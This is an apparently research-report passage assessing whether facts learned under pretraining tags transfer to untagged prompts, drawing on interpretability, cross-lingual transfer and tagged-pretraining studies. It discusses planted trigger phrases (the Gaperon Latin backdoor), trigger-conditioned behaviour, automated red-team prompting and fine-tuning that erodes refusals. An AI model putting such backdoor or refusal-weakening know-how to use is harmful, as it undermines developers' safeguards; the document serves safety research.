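The usual account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two early models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly. In a typical one, "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the answer is Apple.

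Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name. In the early layers, the MLP sublayers add information about the subject to that token's hidden state, until nearly half of the 50 tokens most strongly associated with the state are words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, ablating the early MLP sublayers, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while ablating attention reduced it by less than 30%.

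Information about the relation then moves to the last position in the prompt, where attention uses it to pick out the right answer from the subject's enriched state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer scored highest of all words in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position.

Geva and colleagues worked out this order by preventing the last position from attending to chosen words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, mostly when done in earlier layers. The steps overlap somewhat, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject also reaches the last position through the words that express the relation.

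A tag at the start of a document could affect any of these steps, since every later position can attend to it. It might change the subject's state so much that the model adds the fact only when the tag is present. Or the model might add the fact either way but fail to pick it out at the last position when the tag is missing. The fact would then still be available inside the network, and a different prompt might bring it out.

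### Facts that a model has learned but can't retrieve

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of failure by training two copies of the language model Pythia-410M on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy read 1,000 facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other also read each fact as a question, a dialogue, a command and "Capital of A: B."

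In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how they recall these facts must therefore come from the first stage. The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital for 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight training runs. Neither stage used any of the prompts below the first row.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
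|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The copy trained only on statements had learned the new facts just as well, but it couldn't retrieve them from the list form in the second row. Its score on that form stayed at zero even after training four times as long on the new facts.

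In the first stage, the model learned a way of retrieving facts that did not depend on the particular facts it was trained on. When Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital in that stage, the model still answered 68% of the list and colon prompts correctly for the new facts. When the first stage covered currencies instead, it answered 94% correctly.

Showing the model a small share of the new facts in other forms also helped it recall the rest. When 5% of the new facts appeared in all five forms during the second stage, recall of the others from the list prompt rose from 0% to 38%, and with 20% it rose to 74%.

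A model's earlier training affects how badly it fails at first. After training on statements alone, recall from the list form was 4.0% in a larger Pythia model, 4.8% in Llama-3.2-1B and 60.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These are all small models that learned short, repetitive sentences.

Much larger models trained on ordinary text also store facts that they can't readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if it could answer four differently worded questions about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. Across models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly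 known.

Calderon and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show what blocked recall. The results do suggest that a test of cross-tag transfer should let the model reason before answering, since a quick answer may understate what it can retrieve without the tag.

### The state just before the answer

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the context state, the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They gave the statement-trained model the list prompt but replaced its context state in an early layer with the one it produced for "The capital of X is". This raised recall from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement in the statement prompt lowered recall there from 99.7% to 2.3%. Recall did not improve when they inserted a random state of the same size or replaced the state at the country's name instead.

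A state copied from a prompt about the same country could have contained the answer. To rule this out, the researchers copied states from prompts about other countries, and recall still reached 95.1%. With states from prompts about currencies, it reached 94.6%. These states didn't contain the right capital, so the model must have already stored it and retrieved it using the country's name in the list prompt.

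The result is less surprising in the earliest layers, where replacing the context state mostly just replaces the last word. Rewriting the list prompt to end in "is" raised recall to 94.8%. A state from "The weather today is", which names no country, restored 73.4% at the layer where the main result was measured. Two layers later it restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts about countries still restored 70 to 78%. By that layer, the state at "is" apparently represented something closer to a request for information about a country.

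Much of the effect came from a single direction in the space of hidden states. Jang and colleagues found it by subtracting the context state for "The value of X:" from the one for "The value of X is". Adding this direction to the context state of the list prompt raised recall to 92.1%. The average difference between the statement and list states restored 94.5% recall, but only 1.0% after they removed this direction from it. Removing the direction had little effect in Qwen, so the model had other ways of retrieving the facts.

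In the first toy model, which is linear, a vector that a tag adds to every input can absorb what the facts have in common but cannot hide the differences between them. In a real transformer, later layers can respond to a single common direction in a way that enables or blocks recall of hundreds of facts at once. A tag could therefore block a whole collection by making a small change to the context state, and anyone with access to the model's internals could undo the block with little effort.

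The same method could show whether a missing tag is blocking recall. A researcher would copy the context state from a tagged question about one fact into an untagged question about another. If the model then answered the untagged question correctly, it must have stored that fact but been unable to retrieve it without the tag.

### Changing the state while the model learns

The context state also matters during training. Jang and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same statements, but added a vector to the context state just before each new capital. The vector moved the state towards the one produced by a randomly chosen form: a list, a question or "Capital of X:". For some sentences they added no vector. They calculated the vectors from the first-stage facts, so the model never saw a new fact in any of these forms. After training, they tested the model without adding vectors.

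Recall from "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after training with random vectors of the same size. In Qwen it rose from 48.2% to 99.3%, but random vectors also raised it to 72.2%. Recall from the original statement form hardly changed in either model. The researchers calculated the vectors from three other forms, though all three also end in a colon.

The model learns the facts in a tagged document while the tag is present, so the tag's effect on the context state during training should influence which prompts can retrieve those facts later. An untagged question should retrieve them if the tag hardly changes the state, since the question will produce nearly the same state. If the tag changes the state a great deal, recall may depend on a state that untagged questions don't produce. A developer who wants transfer could try moving the context state towards its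 untagged form during some of the tagged training, without changing the documents.

### Why a distant prefix may be a weak barrier

Recall in these experiments depended mostly on the words nearest the answer. Jang and colleagues wrote sixteen prompts and, for each, counted how many words just before the answer matched the end of "The capital of X is". Average recall was about 2% with one matching word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four.

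Text further back made almost no difference. With an unrelated 30-token passage before each request, the statement-trained model still scored 0.0% on the list form, and its score on the statement form went from 99.5% to 100%. The model trained on five forms went from 97.7% to 99.5% on the list form.

This finding is the closest to tagging. A tag usually stands at the start of a document, far from most of its facts, so an untagged question can end in the same words as a tagged one. The missing tag could block recall only if its absence greatly changed the context state from that distance, and the 30-token passage evidently did not have such a large effect.

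However, the passage had never been a marker in training. Jang and colleagues had scattered the target facts through Wikipedia text, about seven sentences apart, and each fact appeared about eleven times. The text before a fact kept changing and didn't help predict the capital, so training would favor ignoring it. A disallowed tag helps predict what follows because it appears before every document of a certain kind. Zhou and Zhang pasted random strings into stories and encyclopedia articles, and found that a model can come to depend on earlier text when that text always comes from the same source.

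The test also added something unfamiliar to a prompt that already worked, whereas running a tagged model without its tag removes something that was always present when the model learned the facts. A closer test would put the same passage before every target fact and ordinary text before other facts during training, then leave the passage out afterwards.

### Markers that a model has learned to use

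Two studies of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, show how a trained marker can reach the context state. Gaperon's developers planted a three-word Latin phrase in the pretraining text. When an English prompt ends with this phrase, the model continues in French, and the version with 8 billion parameters does so 98.9% of the time.

Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal through that model's 32 layers. Between layers 3 and 7, attention gathers information from the phrase into the last position. Many attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, contribute to this, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Most of the conversion of the signal into French words then happens in the last layer's small network. Corrupting the last position at any layer removed almost all of the effect, so the marker acts through the same state that controlled recall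 in Jang's experiments.

In the middle and later layers, linear probes trained to distinguish ordinary French from English did not detect the signal. They classified the state as English even though the model was about to produce French. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probe, which found no record of the tag, could have missed a signal in the same way.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten attention heads that respond most to a phrase that triggers a switch to another language with the ten that matter most when the preceding text is really in that language. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two groups shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. The models had learned the trigger partly by reusing the mechanism that normally selects the output language.

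The choice of language is a propensity, so these results don't show that a marker can hide facts. The phrase also came immediately before the text the model had to write, so the results don't show how well such a signal persists over a long document. But they weaken the argument from the 30-token passage, because a trained marker can change the context state far more than unfamiliar text of a similar length.

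Training with a prefix can also change the hidden states a model produces for text without the prefix. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* used classifiers on these states to show that models trained with prefixes are worse at inferring a document's type.

### When fine-tuning adds one vector

Some out-of-context learning may have a simpler explanation than the retrieval of separate facts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on several tasks from earlier studies. In one, the model learned to prefer risky or safe choices and then had to describe its attitude to risk. In others, it had to identify a city from distances or a mathematical function from examples.

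The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additional matrices, and in the main analysis applied it to a single layer. Except in a task with a trigger phrase, what these matrices added to the hidden states lay almost entirely along one direction, even when the model processed an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed vector that moves the model towards some general concept, such as caution.

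Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. The vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the tasks without a trigger. For the city and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared, rather than throughout the text. They suggest that the model already had a representation of the concept, connected to many other abilities, and that training only had to activate it.

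A vector that training adds to every input also affects untagged ones, which could explain how a disposition spreads beyond the documents that taught it. This explanation applies less easily to collections of facts. For example, it can't explain how a model learns a thousand capitals, because the same vector can't supply a different answer for each country.

In the trigger-phrase task, the model had to choose the risky option when the phrase was present and the safe option otherwise. Adding a steering vector to the last token made the model do this almost perfectly on new examples, even though the researchers added the same vector whether or not the phrase was there. They suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the phrase when it is present. When they restored the original attention queries, which determine where the last token attends, the phrase no longer affected the model's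 choice. A constant change to a network can therefore produce different behaviour in tagged and untagged contexts.

Neither method passed the out-of-context part of this task, which was to report that a trigger existed, and both scored below the original model. The task therefore shows that one vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that it can make a model report that the behaviour has a trigger.

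Unlike these experiments, training with tags mixes the tagged documents with ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured the bias that fine-tuning on a single subject leaves in a model's hidden states. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the bias, although in one model it never fully disappeared. A constant vector would make ordinary text harder to predict, so training on that text should discourage it. A constant vector is therefore a less likely explanation when the tagged documents are a small part of a pretraining corpus.

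### Whether two contexts use the same neurons

Patching shows that a state can restore recall, but not whether a model stores a fact in the same place for two contexts. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) used ablation to test this across languages. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, including 16 that learned English and one other language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese). The models for each language pair differed only in their tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Some tokenizers divided a fixed vocabulary among 419 languages, while others covered only the model's two languages.

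For each fact that a model knew in both languages, the researchers identified the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each. They ablated each group separately and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell in one of the languages. They also ablated neurons that they had identified from a different fact, to estimate the damage to recall in general. The causal transfer rate is

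(drop from other-language neurons − baseline) / (drop from same-language neurons − baseline),

where each baseline is the drop from ablating the corresponding neurons for a different fact.

In an invented example, ablating same-language neurons lowers the log-probability by 8, ablating other-language neurons lowers it by 5.5, and both baselines are 4. The rate is then (5.5 − 4)/(8 − 4), or about 0.38. Subtracting the baselines matters because ablating neurons for a different fact typically lowered the log-probability by 3 to 7, compared with less than 0.02 for random neurons. Without the subtraction, neurons that help with recall in general would count as shared storage of a particular fact.

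Ablating neurons found in one language consistently damaged recall in the other, but usually much less than ablating neurons found in the same language. With the 419-language tokenizer, the ratio of cross-language to same-language damage was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, it rose to 0.61, 0.56 and 0.33, but it did not clearly rise for Chinese. A higher ratio doesn't always mean more cross-language damage. For German, both kinds of damage fell, but same-language damage fell more.

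These figures describe where the models store facts and aren't transfer ratios. The models trained on large amounts of text in both languages, so many of the facts probably appeared in both, whereas a disallowed fact might appear only in tagged documents. But tagged and untagged versions of an English sentence contain the same tokens apart from the tag, so the neurons involved should overlap more than those for French and English. Researchers could check this by identifying a fact's neurons with the tag present and ablating those neurons with the tag absent.

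The study also shows why similar hidden states alone are weak evidence of transfer. Better tokenizers made the hidden states for translated sentences much more alike in the early and middle layers. But they hardly changed how much training on one language improved a model's predictions in the other, compared with a model trained on the second language alone. The study measured this improvement across all kinds of text, so the result doesn't contradict the close relationship that Blum and colleagues found between similarity and the recall of specific facts.

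### Features that several languages share

Evidence from a much larger model suggests that separate contexts can also share the steps of a computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced how these features influenced one another and tested the results by intervening in the original model.

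In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used similar features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with features that tracked the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

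The interventions provide stronger evidence than the overlap. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Switching from opposites to synonyms took an unnaturally strong intervention, with the synonym features set to six times their activity in the English prompt.

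Lindsey and colleagues tested how general this is by comparing the features active in paragraphs and in their translations. The features overlapped most in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. English was still the default output language.

The researchers chose the detailed examples from their successes, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude had also learned words such as "small" and "large" from text in all three languages. The experiments show that Claude can use the same mechanism in several contexts, but not that it can retrieve a fact in a context where the fact never appeared.

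*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a similar method on models trained with different proportions of English and other languages. Shared representations formed even when no language was dominant. The researchers could change the output language by altering a few features in the final layers. If a tag acted mainly through features like these, removing the tag would change the style or language of an answer but leave the earlier steps of recall intact.

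## Facts learned in one language and asked in another

Multilingual models provide a large natural test of weight sharing. They use one set of weights for every language, almost any word identifies its language, and many facts appear on the web mainly in one language. If a model learned a fact only from German text and can state it in Korean, the knowledge has transferred between two contexts that could easily have been stored separately in the model. Researchers have run this test on much larger models than those Blum and colleagues trained on artificial languages. However, they usually don't control the training text, so it is often unclear which facts appeared in which language.

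### How skills cross between languages

The early evidence came from multilingual BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Its developers trained it on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without translated sentence pairs or language labels. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, 2019) fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in one language and tested it in others. After fine-tuning on English, it labelled 89% of words correctly in German and 92% in Italian, compared with 97% in English. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly without having seen any labelled words in the Hindi script. After fine-tuning on English, it labelled only 49% of Japanese words correctly, possibly because the two languages order words differently. Wu and Dredze (*Beto, Bentz, Becas*, 2019) tested five tasks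 across 39 languages and found the model competitive with the best published methods for this kind of transfer.

Pires and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states for 5,000 sentences and their translations. They averaged the difference between the English and German states, then added this average to every English state. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German state belonged to the correct translation more than half the time. Changing the language therefore acts partly like adding the common vector in the first toy model, which leaves the differences between inputs intact.

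### Taking the shared weights away

One early explanation was that words common to both languages, such as numbers and names, cause a model to align the rest of the two vocabularies. K, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) by inventing "Fake-English", which is English with every character replaced by one that no other language uses. They trained models on two languages at a time, then fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model fine-tuned in English scored 72.3% in Spanish, and one fine-tuned in Fake-English scored 70.9%. The differences for Hindi and Russian were smaller.

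Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested weight sharing directly. Their two-language models had eight layers. In some, each language had its own copy of the lower layers, and sometimes also its own embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The table shows accuracy on the same kind of sentence task after fine-tuning in English, where guessing would score 33%.

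| Weights that each language had to itself | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Layers 1–6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Embeddings and layers 1–6 | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

Separating the lowest three layers reduced transfer modestly. With the embeddings and six layers separate, transfer to Russian and Chinese almost disappeared, although the languages still shared the top two layers. Removing all shared vocabulary while keeping the layers shared lowered scores by only about one point on average. This experiment is the most direct evidence that shared weights cause transfer, because the researchers changed the sharing and kept the text the same. It may overstate the effect somewhat, because fine-tuning changed only the shared layers, which left the models that shared less with fewer weights for learning the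 task.

Wu and colleagues also found that models trained separately on different languages develop similar internal states, which a single linear map can align. Separate models can therefore store knowledge in much the same structure, but neither can use the other's knowledge without such a map.

Sharing most of the weights doesn't guarantee transfer, either. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained small BERT models on Bible text in English and Fake-English. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its hidden states matched words and sentences with their translations. The small model scored 0.70 when the languages shared position vectors, which encode each token's position, and 0.30 when each language had its own. A much larger model scored 0.58 with shared vectors and 0.01 with separate ones, although it fitted its training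 text better than the small one. Spare capacity and language-specific position vectors together let the model represent the two languages separately, as we would expect from the argument about limited storage. However, the score measures how similar the representations are, not whether the model can use a fact learned in one language when asked in another.

Separate position vectors in effect mark every token. K and colleagues also tried something closer to a tag, a single end-of-sentence token that differed by language. Accuracy went from 70.9% to 72.2% in Spanish, stayed at 59.6% in Hindi and went from 65.7% to 65.3% in Russian. The marker didn't hinder transfer, but it added no information because the words already identified the language. A tag on an English document, by contrast, may be the only early sign of the document's type, so the result is weaker evidence about tags than it first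 appears.

### Why facts cross less well than skills

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether facts transfer between languages. It draws 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and translates each question into the other 11. One example asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The transfer score is how often a model answers correctly in the other languages when it answered the same question correctly in the source language. GPT-4o scored 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0%, while four smaller open models scored between 17% and 40%.

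*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, June 2026) reports scores for 20 newer models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest transfer score at 78.0%, followed by the same model with less thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.0%.

These scores are hard to interpret because models answer inconsistently. If a model gets a question right half the time in every language, its knowledge transfers perfectly, yet its expected transfer score is 50%. A model that becomes more reliable in the source language will therefore seem to transfer more. Bajpai and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question ten times in each language and fitting a line through the success rates. The slope, which they call the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, is 100% if a model does equally well in both languages. Between the two sizes of the open model GPT-OSS,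 the ordinary transfer score rose from 53.5% to 61.0%, but the adjusted score rose only from 80.1% to 82.2%.

The adjusted score can also be used to compare facts with skills. The table shows the score for ECLeKTic, for multiple-choice questions that require reasoning, and for school mathematics.

| Model | ECLeKTic facts | Reasoning questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
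| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.5% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.8% | 77.2% | 95.3% |

Bajpai and colleagues consider the two skill benchmarks nearly solved as tests of transfer, while progress on ECLeKTic has been much slower. Part of the difference may arise because the training text contains arithmetic in many languages, so a model could have learned the skill without transferring it from English. The BERT experiments isolate transfer better because their labelled examples came from only one language. They also showed strong transfer between similar languages.

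The fact scores also have the opposite weakness. A language whose Wikipedia lacks an article may still have web pages that mention the fact, and neither score subtracts what a model could have learned from those pages.

Models have more trouble recalling the fact than using it across languages. When Goldman and colleagues put the source passage into the prompt in its original language, the share of questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in both languages rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. Naming only the source language raised it to 41.4%, and also giving the article's title raised it to 47.4%. The model had evidently stored some facts that it didn't recall from the question alone, like the unrecalled facts that Calderon and colleagues found. Thinking before answering also helped. With minimal thinking, Gemini 3 Flash had a transfer score of 68.0%, ten points below its usual level.

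Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested how well models use facts supplied in the prompt, choosing facts that postdated each model's training. They gave the models two documents in different languages, only one of which contained the answer. Closed models did about equally well whichever language the question was in, but three small open models had gaps of 12 to 18 points. When the two documents contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. A model that learned conflicting accounts from tagged and untagged text might similarly choose between them by context, although they tested only documents in the prompt, not stored knowledge.

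### Removing a fact from one language

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled what a model read. They continued training an English model of 572 million parameters on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to limit forgetting. Before this training, they deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of 500 test facts. For example, because one fact was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, they deleted every Persian sentence that named Einstein.

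The researchers then tested the facts in both languages. For each fact, the model chose among five versions of a sentence, one with the right answer and four with similar wrong ones. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers were other major Iranian cities, so that the model could infer little from the person's name alone. The table shows accuracy in Persian for all the facts, then separately for those the model got right and wrong in English.

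| Training | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| English, then Persian without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The model trained on all the Persian text could have learned a fact from either language, so its 59.7% doesn't measure transfer. Deleting the subjects prevents the model from learning the facts directly from Persian. The resulting drop didn't come from having less text, because deleting a similar amount of unrelated text left accuracy unchanged (last row). This leaves a transfer score of 39.9%.

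Some of that is guessing. With five options, chance is 20%, and the English-only model scored 26.0% in Persian, which Oji and colleagues treat as the empirical floor. Facts that a model gets right in English might also be easier to guess in any language. But the difference between the two groups of facts was only 3.4 points for the English-only model. After training on Persian without the subjects, it was 15.5 points, so some English knowledge had become available in Persian.

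The model scored 51.6% in English and 32.4% in Persian. Using the floor of 26.0% in place of a filtered model's score gives a rough transfer ratio of 6.4/25.6, or 0.25. The floor is an imperfect substitute because it comes from a model that lacked Persian, whereas a proper filtered model would have trained on the same Persian text and on English text without the facts.

Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer gave a misleading transfer score of 48.9%, probably because the model pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. Anyone training a filtered model to compare with a tagged one faces the same risk and should remove whole passages about the subject.

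In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral Persian ones that contained the name but not the fact, and accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that the model formed a shallow, Persian-only representation of the subject, or that the repetitive sentences harmed the model in general. If the first explanation is right, untagged text that often mentions a subject without the disallowed fact could make the fact harder to recall without the tag.

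Facts transferred better when their subjects were common in the English text. The transfer score was near the floor for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in English and between 46% and 51% for those mentioned 100,000 to 10 million times. It was also lower for facts about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects (25.0%) than for the rest (41.5%). But the model was right about the Persian-related facts only 21.1% of the time in English, about what guessing would achieve, so it had hardly any knowledge to transfer. The comparison doesn't show whether a rare fact transfers poorly once a model has learned it well.

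The study used one small model and one pair of languages. The model learned English before Persian, whereas a developer would more likely mix tagged and untagged documents throughout training. Persian is also a hard case because it shares neither a script nor much vocabulary with English.

### The same name in another script

Differences in script may account for much of the difficulty. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) analyses five models that write out their reasoning before answering. It uses ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, another collection of questions about local facts. Its regression controls for the model, the fact's source language, and how well the model understands written text in the question's language.

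With these controls, accuracy was 12.1 points lower on ECLeKTic and 13.3 points lower on MultiLoKo when the question was in a different script from the source. Within a script, asking in another language made no significant difference, though that doesn't prove transfer is complete. Across the 20 models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, the adjusted transfer score on ECLeKTic averaged 79.1% within a script and 61.7% across scripts, but these averages include weaker models and don't control for reading ability in each language. On mathematics they found almost no effect of script (89.6% within a script and 89.1% across scripts), so the barrier seems to concern particular facts and names.

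Bandarkar and colleagues tested the role of names by starting a model's reasoning with the main name in the question, spelled as in the source language. As a control, they used the same opening words without the name. Supplying the name raised average ECLeKTic accuracy across three models by 2.1 points when the source and question languages used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they used the same script.

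They then fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about transliteration (spelling a name in another script). The examples taught the models to consider what the original name might have been before trying to recall the fact. One model's ECLeKTic accuracy rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, and the improvements were larger on questions that crossed scripts. Better reasoning can therefore recover some stored facts, but these gains are small compared with a gap of 12 or 13 points. Some of that gap may also come from the questions, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script.

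### Asking in English about facts from elsewhere

A model can recall facts better in another language than in English, even though English dominates most training data. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) tested models on exam-style questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic collections, asked in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell in English from 71.7% to 61.2% on the Chinese questions, from 78.1% to 67.6% on the Korean ones and from 83.8% to 77.5% on the Arabic ones. GPT-4o mini also did worse in English on all three. Two open models did worse in English on the Chinese and Korean questions but better on the Arabic ones, which suggests that they read Arabic less well.

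Telling a model to think in the source language and answer in English helped a little. On the Chinese questions, it raised Gemini's accuracy in English from 61.2% to 64.4%. Naming the source language produced a similar gain on ECLeKTic, and both results suggest that a cue to where a fact came from can aid recall. For a model trained on tagged documents, restoring the tag would be such a cue.

Kang and Kim also gave Llama 3.1 70B further training on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. Its accuracy on the Korean questions went from 65.5% to 65.3% when they asked in Korean, and from 62.8% to 62.9% when they asked in English. The statements seem to have taught the model little that the test covered, since its score didn't improve even in Korean. There was therefore almost nothing to transfer into English, though Kang and Kim take the result as a failure of transfer.

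One variant put "Let's think in Korean" before every training statement. The model then scored 64.5% in English, close to the 64.6% scored after training on English translations. A short prefix during training could conceivably make facts easier to recall in another context, but the test had only 1,345 questions, so a difference of under two points may well be chance.

### How a tag differs from a language

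Transfer should be easier from tagged to untagged text than between languages, because removing a tag leaves every word of a question in place. Names should also help, since they keep their usual spelling in an untagged question. The Persian model had to recognise names it had never seen in Persian script and judge answers written in that script. The results for languages with a common script are therefore a better guide to tags than the results for Persian, though even those languages differ in most of their words. Tests of tags also avoid translation errors and differences in how well the model reads each language, both of which make transfer between languages look weaker than it is.

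Other differences, however, suggest that knowledge transfers less well across tags than across languages. The web states many facts in more than one language, and in Blum's experiments these shared facts helped other facts transfer. A disallowed tag may mark a narrow collection whose contents appear almost nowhere else, which should reduce transfer. Training after the main run may widen the difference, because developers generally want a model to know the same things in every language, while those who use a disallowed tag may train the model to withhold what it learned under that tag.

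So for a tag on a broad mix of ordinary English documents, transfer is likely to be well above the rough ratio of 0.25 from the Persian experiment. For a tag on a narrow collection with little overlap, the language results don't set a lower limit on transfer. Researchers could measure both cases by adapting the design of Oji and colleagues to a single language. They would remove a set of subjects from the untagged text, keep the documents about those subjects under a tag, and ask the model about them without the tag. A second model, trained without any of the text about those subjects, would provide the filtered score that the Persian study lacked.

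## Language models trained with tags on real text

Several groups have trained language models on ordinary web pages, textbooks or code with tags attached. These models are closer to the case this report considers than models trained on invented facts or pairs of languages. However, most of their developers wanted cleaner output or faster learning, and few asked whether the model could still use facts without the tag. We therefore have to infer what their results imply about transfer, and the implications differ for propensities and knowledge.

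### What tags do to a model's writing

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards. Each had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For each of three tasks (offensive language, personal data and Python code style), they compared ordinary training with tagging, filtering and three methods that penalise bad text or give it less weight.

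Tagging reduced the classifier's average offensiveness score more than tenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, ranking first or second on every task and beating tagging on code style.

The researchers then had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output, using the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. The tagged and filtered models generally resisted these prompts best, but their scores were still rising after ten rounds. A successful attack on the tagged model isn't evidence that its bad sentences transferred, because attacks succeeded on the filtered model too.

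In this design every kind of text has a tag, and the tests used the "good" one. The "good" tag is the counterpart of an untagged context because bad text never appeared with it. The main tests never used the "bad" tag, so there is no score with that tag, and none of them tested knowledge of facts that appeared only in bad sentences.

Tags worked better when they were present from the start. On personal data, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway through and 0.0023 when they were introduced for the last tenth. *Safety Pretraining* reports a larger difference in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model to be an assistant that refuses harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals. They then measured the share of harmful requests the model complied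 with, which is the paper's main measure. It was about 30% when the warning token appeared only in the assistant training and about 8% when it appeared in pretraining.

The same study also trained models without the token, adding one kind of data at a time.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus careful rewrites of milder unsafe text | 33.6% |
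| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such text is harmful | 20.0% |
| All of these measures, with warning tokens in unsafe text | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

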